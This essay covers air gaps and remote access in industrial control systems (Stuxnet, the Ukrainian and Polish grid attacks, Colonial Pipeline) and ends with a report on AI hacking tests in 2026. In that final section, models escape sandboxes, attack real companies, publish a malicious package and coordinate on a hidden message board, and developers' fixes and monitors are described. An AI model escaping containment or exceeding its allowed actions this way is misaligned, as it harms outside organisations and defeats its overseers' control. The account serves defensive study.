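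Instructions written in advance can also go out of date. Iran changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades over time, and each change would have made the pressure attack useless. If the plant had a hypothetical 5 per cent chance each month of changing some detail the code depended on, the code would have about a 29 per cent chance of still working after two years. An attacker with a live connection could have noticed the change and sent a new version.

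The attackers did have some contact with the malware outside the plant. Infected computers that could reach the internet sent their names, addresses and basic configuration to the attackers' servers, which the attackers could also use to modify the campaign. Iran's telecommunications provider blocked this traffic in August 2010. Even before then, the attackers could not remove the code from an infected controller. Langner argues that even if the president had ordered them to call off the attack, they could have done so only by telephoning the plant and asking its engineers to reload the controllers.

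The attackers also had to get the code right without practising on the real plant. Langner concludes that they must have built a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges and run real uranium hexafluoride through it, because empty centrifuges respond quite differently to changes in pressure and speed. They needed to know the plant's layout, its equipment and even how its pressure sensors were calibrated. In *A Cyber Disagreement*, a 2014 exchange with his critic Lucas Kello, the political scientist Jon Lindsay points to years of planning and reconnaissance, and to a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. The sum covers more than Stuxnet, but leaves out the staff and equipment that the intelligence agencies already had.

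We can't attribute this whole cost to the air gap. Langner estimates that well over half of the development cost went into disguising the attack as ordinary breakdowns. The attackers would have wanted that disguise, and needed to understand centrifuges, at a connected plant too. Because of the gap, they also needed a courier or infected contractors, and code that could act unsupervised. Rehearsal mattered more as well, because they had little chance to correct a mistake. Nobody outside the operation knows how much these extra requirements cost.

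Isolation also contributed to the malware's discovery. The early version spread only when someone carried it, and nobody noticed it for years, although a copy was in a public database. The later version had to get from the contractors to the plant on its own, so its makers gave it the ability to spread and several valuable Windows exploits, which made it far more conspicuous. In 2010 VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, found it and alerted the rest of the industry. Langner suspects that by then the attackers cared less about secrecy, and may even have seen some benefit in revealing what they could do. If so, the need to cross the air gap only partly explains the exposure.

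### About 1,000 centrifuges

The usual estimate of the damage comes from *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), a preliminary assessment by the Institute for Science and International Security. It concluded that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the plant had 8,692 installed at its peak in November 2009, so the loss was over a tenth of the total.

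A thousand is close to 984, the number of centrifuges in six cascades, and Stuxnet could coordinate its speed attack across six cascades at a time. The match suggests that Stuxnet caused the breakage, but Albright and colleagues wrote only that the breakage "could have resulted" from it. Langner is more cautious still, because nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected and the problems might have had another cause. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet likely took out 1000 Iranian nuclear fuel centrifuges* reports that Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president at the time, admitted that malicious software had caused trouble in "a limited number" of centrifuges, but he had a reason to play down the damage.

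Sanger's figure is similar but may not refer to the same event. He reported that, a few weeks after the worm was detected around the world, the last of a series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning. This would put the loss in the summer of 2010, at least several months after the replacements that Albright and colleagues identified. There may have been two episodes, or one account may have the date wrong, so neither figure can be taken as confirming the other.

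### How long was Iran delayed?

Langner estimates a setback of about two years, and Lewis (2020) cites a similar range of a year and a half to two years. The Institute for Science and International Security saw a more limited effect. In a passage that Iran Times quotes, it concluded that the attack delayed the centrifuge programme at Natanz in 2010 and helped slow the plant's expansion, but did not stop or even delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium. PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, had quoted only the part about the uranium build-up.

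Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. A plant can grow more slowly than planned and still add to its stock of uranium every month. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in storage, so losing 1,000 did not necessarily reduce output for long. Iran caused some of the delay itself by shutting down many cascades for months, which probably prevented further damage.

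Any figure for the delay also depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet, given that its machines were already breaking and it faced other pressures. In a talk summarised by the Hertie School in Berlin, Lindsay described Stuxnet as one part of some twenty years of covert campaigns and diplomacy. This makes it difficult to attribute a particular number of months of delay to Stuxnet alone.

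### What Lindsay and Langner think the case proves

Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet was so complicated to build that it shows attack is harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally assume. Many people drew nearly the opposite conclusion and saw Stuxnet as the start of an era in which weak states or small groups could cripple strong states through their computers. But on the usual attribution, two of the most capable states in the world spent years on an attack that slightly increased their advantage over a weaker one.

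He also argues that the need for secrecy limited how much harm the attackers could do, because the damage had to be small enough to pass for bad luck. Once the secret was out, Iran received free analysis and software fixes from researchers around the world. Kello had cited the enormous cost of defending against such attacks, but Lindsay replies that Iran seems to have spent very little and had neglected cheap precautions such as changing default passwords and fixing publicly known flaws.

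Langner agrees that the damage was limited but thinks this makes Stuxnet a poor guide to later attacks. An attacker who does not mind being caught can skip the disguise, which accounted for over half of Stuxnet's development cost. Power stations and chemical plants in many countries use standard equipment from a few suppliers, so an attacker can learn how one plant works and apply most of that knowledge to others. On this view, an attack on many ordinary plants would not require the resources of a state.

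Both arguments are sound within limits. Lindsay's applies best to secret attacks on a single, unusual and isolated target, and much less well to an open attack on common equipment. Langner's applies to the control systems, which are similar from plant to plant, but an attacker would still have to get into each one. Reaching a plant with no network link requires a contractor or a drive, which is much harder to repeat at a hundred sites than a login over the internet. Isolation may therefore be more valuable against attacks on many plants than it was at Natanz. Lindsay (2025) keeps to his general position in *Age of Deception*, which argues that complex digital systems give attackers more ways both to deceive and to be deceived.

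### Should plants still rely on air gaps?

At the Senate hearing in November 2010, Sean McGurk of the Department of Homeland Security held up an object containing the worm and called it "simple and innocuous." Senators used the case to argue for new security legislation. Some security engineers, including Byres, cited Stuxnet as proof that air gaps do not work, while others recommended stricter ones.

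Langner was scathing about the second group. He wrote that advice to install air gaps ignored "one of the most basic lessons" of Stuxnet: an attacker can cross an air gap by infecting the computers of contractors who have permission to enter. Blocking network traffic does not stop an engineer from plugging a laptop directly into a control cabinet. He was equally doubtful about antivirus software, and about patches, since much of the attack used legitimate features of the Siemens equipment. The supplier took two years to patch one of the weaknesses Stuxnet had exploited, and others still had no patch when he wrote.

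His position is less extreme than his tone, since in the same passage he calls separating networks "a good thing per se" but insufficient. Byres likewise objects to relying on it alone. An owner who accepts this could keep the gap and lend contractors laptops that never leave the site, or test every file on a separate machine first. These precautions would have made the attack on Natanz harder, although a test machine might have missed code that stayed inactive until it detected a particular arrangement of centrifuges. Lewis notes that air gaps were still recommended practice a decade after Stuxnet was discovered.

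Natanz was also an extreme case. The attackers were probably two governments that cared deeply about this one plant, and the defenders appear to have left default passwords in place. The outcome gives us little idea of how often an air gap would fail against a criminal gang, or how a better-run plant would have fared against the same attackers.

Published accounts contain no sign that Iran had gradually connected the centrifuge controllers to outside networks for convenience. Stuxnet is therefore evidence that an air gap can be breached, but not that owners tend to erode one. It supports the claim that isolation made an attack more expensive and harder to control but did not stop a determined state.

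## Power grids attacked through remote access: Ukraine 2015 and Poland 2025

In December 2015, intruders used remote access to three Ukrainian electricity companies to open circuit breakers from the operators' own screens, whereas the attackers at Natanz had no live connection to the machines. The Ukrainian attack and a series of attacks in Poland ten years later are two of the best-documented examples of the risks owners took by connecting their control systems.

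### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut the power at three regional distribution companies within 30 minutes of each other, and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. These figures come from CISA's alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on an American team's interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The team could not check the technical evidence independently. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, also drew on malware samples and some logs, and supports this account. It says the attackers disconnected at least 27 substations but lists 30 at one company alone, so the total must have been higher.

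The attackers began in the spring by emailing infected documents to office staff. They then spent at least six months inside the companies' networks, collecting passwords and learning how each company ran its grid. Staff could log in to the control network from the office network, apparently with only a password, so an intruder with the password looked like an employee. On the day of the attack, the intruders took over the operators' workstations and locked the staff out. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes workers who "watched helplessly" as substations went down.

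The attackers caused the blackout with the power companies' normal control software, which worked as designed. Early reports blamed malware, but SANS and E-ISAC found that none of the malware could have caused the outage. They suggest that the companies were attractive targets because they had automated many substations, which allowed the breakers to be opened remotely.

The attackers also tried to slow the repairs. They erased computers, disabled the devices that pass commands to substations, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. They flooded one company's call centre with thousands of calls so that customers could not get through.

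Operators took their SCADA systems offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand. They restored power within six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *CyOTE Case Study Ukraine 2015* (2025). The recovery depended on equipment that people could still operate manually and staff who knew how. The companies were still running under restrictions when the American alert came out two months later. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, but note that the companies themselves would probably rate it high or critical.

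The US government later attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. In December 2016, Russian hackers used automated malware to open every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv. Operators switched the power back on about an hour later. Greenberg (2019) reports in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction* that the attackers had meant to do far more damage.

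### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They asked for no ransom and seem to have wanted only to destroy. The main account is the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams.

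The attackers targeted the substation connecting each farm to the grid. These substations usually have no staff, and the local distribution company monitors and controls them remotely. At each substation, a single device served as both the firewall and the remote-login gateway. Its login was reachable from the internet and did not require a second proof of identity. Companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites, so one stolen password might have given access to several farms, but the attackers erased too many records for anyone to be sure. Much of the equipment inside still had its factory passwords. Many sites had divided their networks into zones, but this made little difference because the attackers controlled the device that connected the zones.

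The intruders loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, deleted files on others, and reset communications equipment so that nobody could reach it. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the intruders had enough access that they might have disrupted generation. Losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time.

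The large heating plant had shown signs of intrusion since March, though investigators could not confirm that the same group was responsible throughout. On 29 December, the attackers started a program that overwrites files. Security software stopped it after it had started running on more than 100 computers. A second attempt the same day also failed, and customers did not lose heat.

The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* quotes a senior minister who said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. Given that number, the minister was probably talking about the heating plant's customers rather than the wind and solar farms, so the statement may not contradict the finding about grid stability. It is hard to judge how close the plant came to failing, because the attackers were destroying data there and are not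 known to have operated its machinery.

Investigators agreed that Russia was responsible but disagreed about which group carried out the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska pointed to a group that analysts link to the FSB, Russia's security service, while two security companies named a different group with moderate confidence. The attack was formally attributed to the FSB in July 2026.

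### The second heating plant

A smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, lost its steam turbine and water treatment system on the same morning. Contractors were doing maintenance there, so the plant's managers assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* explains that the team investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. The investigation took more than three months.

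The intruders had come through a wind farm, whose mobile router gave them access to a private mobile data network that the distribution company used to communicate with its sites. One of the heating plant's controllers was on this network and still had its factory password. The intruders went through this controller into the plant's control system, which they explored for 11 days before they attacked.

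The intruders tried twice to log in to the plant's firewall and failed. But as at Davis-Besse, the firewall did not protect the plant, because another organisation's line connected behind it. The controller was not on the public internet, so scans that count exposed devices would have missed it.

The distribution company had protected its own network by letting its sites connect to it only through a restricted type of link. But it had set no rules for the routers' management pages, and its mobile network let any device contact any other. CERT Polska surveyed other organisations and found that the same setting was common in Poland, and it believes the setting is widespread abroad too. A wind farm and a heating plant had each joined the network only to communicate with the distribution company, and nobody had decided to connect them to each other.

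Plant staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups. They began while the intruder was still in the network, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. The reset also erased the controllers' logs. Investigators could reconstruct the intruder's route largely because the wind farm's router ran old software that kept some of its records after a reset.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

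The attack on Colonial Pipeline, the most disruptive of these, may never have reached a control system. The company carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Its chief executive told Congress that an employee found a ransom note on the business network shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). The control centre's supervisor ordered a halt, and by 6:10 staff had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline.

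They did this because they did not know where the attack had started or how far it had gone, and they wanted to keep it out of the control system if it was not there already. The connection between the two networks was enough to stop the pipeline, even if no malware ever crossed it. Staff could have kept pumping if they had been able to close the boundary quickly and confirm nothing had got through. The company believes the intruders entered through an old remote-login profile that nobody was supposed to be using.

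Staff returned some local lines to manual operation within hours, but the company did not begin restarting the whole system until the evening of 12 May. Meanwhile, people rushed to buy fuel, and parts of the East Coast ran short. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, many of the older workers who knew how to run the pipeline by hand had been retiring. Executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computers would be faster.

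### Was it reasonable to connect?

The known harm from attacks on connected power grids is small. The 2015 attack in Ukraine left 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours, and the 2025 attack in Poland did not interrupt anyone's power or heat.

The gains from remote control are harder to count because they are spread over thousands of ordinary days. The Ukrainian repairs give some idea of them, since engineers took hours to restore power by visiting substations. Breakers also open for ordinary reasons such as storms, and an operator with remote control can often close one again in minutes. If, for illustration, remote control spared each customer one hour of ordinary outages a year, a six-hour blackout would cancel six years of benefit. Connecting would then reduce total outage time as long as such attacks came less than once every six years. For a two-week blackout, the break-even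 rate would be once in 336 years.

This calculation leaves out the savings on staff, which favour connecting. It also treats every hour without power as equally bad, although the tenth day of a winter blackout is surely worse than the first. Still, few companies have suffered an attack like the one in Ukraine, so judging by the known attacks, a utility that connected its substations probably made a sensible choice.

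Remote operation is much easier to justify than these particular connections, since operators could have secured them with far less disruption than giving up remote access. The Polish farms could have changed their factory passwords and required two-factor authentication while keeping nearly all the benefit of remote control. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA recommended data diodes wherever staff only needed to see readings. Where they needed remote control, it recommended that the operator switch access on for a limited time.

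The Colonial case shows that an owner's calculation can leave out most of the damage. The company lost several days of business and paid a ransom, while drivers across the region had trouble finding fuel.

The record of attacks is also incomplete. The failure at the smaller Polish plant would probably have been recorded as a contractor's mistake if the attackers had chosen a different day. Other plants may have had similar failures whose cause their operators never learned. Large blackouts are hard to hide, though, so the missing cases are probably ones in which staff fixed the problem quickly. Including them would raise the number of recorded attacks much more than the total harm.

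Companies also often blame malware for ordinary breakdowns, which made the SANS team privately sceptical of Ukraine's first claims of a cyberattack. CERT Polska wants operators to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than the European Union's reporting law requires, according to The Record.

### Intruders who wait

A count of past attacks leaves out intruders who have access but have not used it. The main example is Volt Typhoon, which the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group that has targeted critical infrastructure in the United States and the Asia-Pacific since 2021. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the group's campaign indicated China had begun preparing to disrupt these systems. Intelligence agencies warn that China might use sabotage to keep the United States and its allies from interfering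 with an invasion of Taiwan.

If this is right, years without an attack are weak evidence of safety. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year of a crisis in which the intruders would certainly strike, the chance of ten quiet years would still be about 82 per cent. An attack during a crisis would also do more harm, because the intruders might hit many utilities in the same week, leaving them to compete for the same engineers, spare parts and outside help.

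There are reasons to expect the harm to stay limited. Access to a utility's network is only the first step towards controlling its machinery, and the attackers in Ukraine needed months to learn how to operate three companies' systems. An intruder who waits for years may also lose access when the owner replaces equipment or changes passwords. Even during the war, cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid have not been reliably effective. The Record, describing a later attack in which the Russian group Sandworm interfered with a facility's circuit breakers, notes that most attacks on the country's energy sector in that period were unsophisticated and did not cause significant disruption. But Russia could also bomb power stations, and a country that wanted to disrupt American utilities without open war would have more reason to rely on hacking.

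Some attackers have wanted to do more damage than they managed. The Australian Signals Directorate cites the 2016 attack on Kyiv and 2017 malware that targeted the systems protecting human life at a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* lists advanced AI among the things making attackers more capable. In the Polish case, CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote part of the program that attacked the manufacturer, but that part ran more slowly than simply overwriting each file would have. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so later attackers may get better results.

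### Planning to disconnect

Governments have responded by asking utilities to prepare to disconnect their control systems in a crisis. In October 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate set a target for operators to be able to keep essential services running for three months with their most important control systems disconnected from everything else. In May 2026, CISA issued guidance modelled on the Australian advice and asked operators to prepare to run alone "for weeks to months", Cybersecurity Dive reports. In July, agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly published detailed instructions in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026).

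This is only a partial return to isolation, since utilities would keep their links, and most of the savings, until the threat was unusually high. It suits the threat from Volt Typhoon fairly well, because a confrontation over Taiwan would probably give some warning.

Disconnecting is less useful against a surprise attack. The intruders in Ukraine prepared unnoticed for months and then struck within half an hour. Operators took their control systems offline only after the power had gone out. Disconnecting deprives an intruder of live control, but it can't stop malware that is already inside and, like Stuxnet, needs no live connection. The Australian agency therefore also asks operators to be able to rebuild their control systems completely from backups kept offline.

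The joint advice uses a fictional electricity transmission company to illustrate gradual disconnection. The table lists the five stages of disconnection alongside the routes that intruders used, or might have used, in the real cases.

| Stage | What the company cuts | Where this might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for staff working elsewhere | Polish wind and solar farms |
| 2 | Remote access from its own offices | Ukraine |
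| 3 | All links between the office and control networks | Colonial |
| 4 | Less important links to other companies' control systems | None of these cases, most likely |
| 5 | Every remaining link | The smaller Polish heating plant |

The heating plant's link to the distribution company would probably have been one of the last to be disconnected, because the two needed it to coordinate. Such a link can stay open through most of a crisis, so the plant still needs to treat it as a possible way in for attackers. CERT Polska now recommends that plants trust private mobile networks no more than the internet if they can't check how those networks are set up.

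### Running without the link

The July advice distinguishes between separating equipment and being able to disconnect it. If a plant's office and control networks share a switch or a server, staff can't cut one off without disrupting the other. The control system can also depend on the office network to check passwords, find other computers, synchronize its clocks or store its backups. These dependencies are harder to see, so an operator can unplug the cable between the networks and find hours later that nobody can log in.

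Most operators can't list the outside companies they rely on, an executive at the security company Elisity says in an article copied on longform.social. Elisity has a commercial interest in this problem, but the claim fits McGurk's experience of owners who were wrong about their own connections. Software licences are another obstacle to running disconnected, according to TechInformed, and CISA has asked equipment suppliers to remove whatever prevents their products from doing so.

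Operating substations without remote access takes staff, who are harder to replace than cables. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 4.2 full-time employees. For 27 substations, roughly the minimum number that the attackers disconnected in Ukraine, that is about 113 people. Not every site would need someone at all hours, but a utility that has run its substations remotely for twenty years may lack the staff and training. The Ukrainian crews had to restore power once, within hours, which is much easier than running a grid by hand for three months.

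The Australian agency says that isolating these systems "will break" business processes, and that staff will have to do by hand whatever used to cross the boundary automatically. While Colonial's control system was unavailable, employees collected readings by hand along the pipeline. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect it, in an effort that lasted days.

During a long disconnection, systems also miss patches and staff have to carry data in on portable drives, as they would with a permanent air gap. The machines that check those drives for malware may stop receiving updates too, so after three months they could miss new malware. The Australian Signals Directorate accepts that some operators cannot fully isolate their systems physically, such as those whose sites are far apart and depend on a phone company's lines. It advises them to encrypt traffic on those lines with separate,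 dedicated equipment and to treat the phone company's network as potentially hostile.

The agencies recommend regular tests that disconnect all the vital systems together, because testing one system alone can miss its dependence on the others. These tests are expensive and carry some risk of an outage, so managers have a reason to postpone them. Colonial's employees had trained to stop the pipeline and did so in about fifteen minutes. Running it for long without its computers required a different skill, which the company was losing as its older workers retired.

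None of this advice is binding in the way the nuclear licensing rules are. CISA has begun to assess how well some organizations that volunteered could run in isolation, and its regional offices will do much of the work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that those offices have lost many people to layoffs, retirements and forced relocations. The agency has permission to hire 329 employees to fill critical vacancies.

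## AI test environments that were meant to be sealed, 2026

Utilities isolate their machinery to keep intruders out, while AI developers isolate tests of a model's hacking ability to protect everyone outside. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of such test environments and broken into real organisations' computers. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that nobody knew was open. OpenAI's models found flaws in a service that the company had deliberately connected to the test environment.

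### Why developers test models with fewer safeguards

Developers measure a model's hacking ability before release to learn what protection it will need. In a common test, the capture-the-flag exercise, the tester invents a company, hides a piece of secret text (the flag) on one of its machines, and asks the model to break in and find it by any method.

Released models come with classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block prohibited work such as writing malware. If the classifiers stayed on during a test, a low score might only show that they had blocked the model. So testers switch them off and rely on isolation to keep the model's attacks inside the exercise. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe only if the tester has contained the exercise properly.

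After its incident, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked the infrastructure around a hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. The chance of an escape is roughly the chance that a model tries, multiplied by the chance that the boundary fails. If removing those safeguards for a test makes attempts a hundred times as common, the boundary has to fail a hundredth as often to keep the risk the same.

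Hacking tests also put unusual strain on a boundary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out that these tests favour models that persist and find ways around obstacles, and that developers run them many thousands of times.

### The connection that Anthropic and its partner missed

Irregular, an outside company, built and helped run some of Anthropic's exercises. The prompts told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said that the tests had run without properly configured isolation controls and that his company corrected this the day it found out, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

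Neither company knew about the connection until OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began the check on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The incidents involved six runs, the earliest from April.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its invented target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

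In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. In the last run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

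The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so an ordinary criminal could probably have done the same damage. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. At that rate, a tester who checked 100 runs before starting would have had a 99.6 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Such rare failures still matter to a developer that runs tests on this scale. The figure doesn't show how a model behaves once it finds an open connection, because the isolation may have held in many of the 141,006 runs.

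Anthropic's first search missed some transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. The company found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A Claude model reviewed the 9.2 million that an automatic first pass had flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

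The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter to Anthropic that the April incident had gone undetected for roughly three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The January incident had gone undetected for about seven months. The criticism seems fair, since Anthropic says it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. The evidence was already in its files, and staff found the first three incidents within two days of starting to look.

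### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its developer intends. The company had told the models they were offline, and it thought they had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

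By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. It said they had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

The strongest evidence came from experiments in which researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through the incident and edited what it could see. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model's internal activity provided only weak evidence that it was less confident than it claimed.

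Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed the target was part of the exercise. The research model tested at length whether it was on the real internet and concluded that someone had built a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it eventually realised its mistake, which Anthropic presented in July as an encouraging sign. In most of the later reruns, however, it kept attacking.

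The two explanations are compatible, and Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But while an accurate prompt might have been enough to prevent the attacks on the July account, the September account implies that testers can't count on a model to notice that the boundary is missing and stop. Realistic exercises make the missing boundary harder to notice, because a convincing fake company gives a model good reason to think that a real one is fake too.

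In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and its successors Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates predict behaviour on the real internet, because the models' output correctly identified the setting as a simulation every time.

### The service that OpenAI left connected

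OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and for many tasks the company switched off their internet access. Models still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal service that fetched packages from public repositories and passed them to the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was meant to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable.

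This was a sensible design by the standards of industrial security, where Byres had argued for managed links over unmonitored ones. But the service had its own internet connection, and many sandboxes used the service with the same login. It therefore linked them indirectly to the internet and to each other, much as the private mobile network in Poland had linked a wind farm to a heating plant.

Models discovered both links during training in May 2026. They found that they could leave files in the service for other models to read, and used it as a message board. They then found flaws that let them contact outside addresses through the service, and shared the method on the board.

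Some of the first attempts to get out came during tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, a model could not finish work on a spreadsheet because the spreadsheet depended on files stored online and the model had no internet access. After a long search for another solution, it tried and failed to get out through the package service. Four days later, another model left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it was missing.

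ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July breach, had a similar problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident. Some models looked for solutions on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many already had the right flag but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the extra break-ins did not improve their scores.

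### The warnings before the July breach

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. The table lists the models' actions beside what the company's staff knew and did, using the dates in OpenAI's two reports.

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service | Around this time, one team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
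| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff took it offline, revoked logins and rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new board | Restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Had not yet detected the intrusion |
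| 19–21 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | Followed up a new alert, stopped the test, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

The break-in at Hugging Face came forty-six days after the service was first used to reach the internet. The team that noticed the activity in May had seen the essential facts, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance. At Davis-Besse, too, the plant's computer engineers had not received a warning about outside connections.

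The decision to restart was probably the most damaging one. Staff had found an intrusion and closed the routes they knew about, but they left the service connected to both the sandboxes and the internet. The models found another flaw within about a day. OpenAI has not published its reasons for restarting so quickly. The simplest explanation is that the staff thought the problem was a security flaw, which they had fixed, and didn't realise that the models would keep looking for others.

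The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. One model copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

Some models that found the message board recognised that the others were attacking a real company and declined to help, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. This didn't prevent the breach, because enough other models were willing to take part.

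### Tests with internet access on purpose

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access during a hacking test so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the models used that access against real targets outside the exercise. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes "sustained action against real people". One of the models was Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Only the terms of the task put these targets off limits, so the models did not have to cross a network boundary to reach them.

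Other developers had similar problems. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems, according to The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

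Anthropic then found less serious problems in its own tests and internal work. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Claude had submitted real forms on websites and worked around site restrictions. In October, the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

### What the developers changed, and the cost

Anthropic concluded that it had mostly relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It drew up rules for every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking, and Anthropic says it follows them itself:

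- The sandbox has no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Testers confirm that each task has a solution.
- The prompt gives the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the setting.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes outside those limits.

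Several of these rules correspond to specific failures. The instruction not to use the internet still makes sense if the connection turns out to be open, whereas the old wording became false. The trial escape takes few resources and would probably have revealed Irregular's open connection, but it works only if the model really tries to get out. If the model held back, the testers would be falsely confident that the environment was sealed.

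OpenAI went further with its network. It removed the package service from the sandboxes completely and now puts two separate layers of isolation around risky work, so that one flaw should not be enough to let a model out. It also requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in tests like these. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work.

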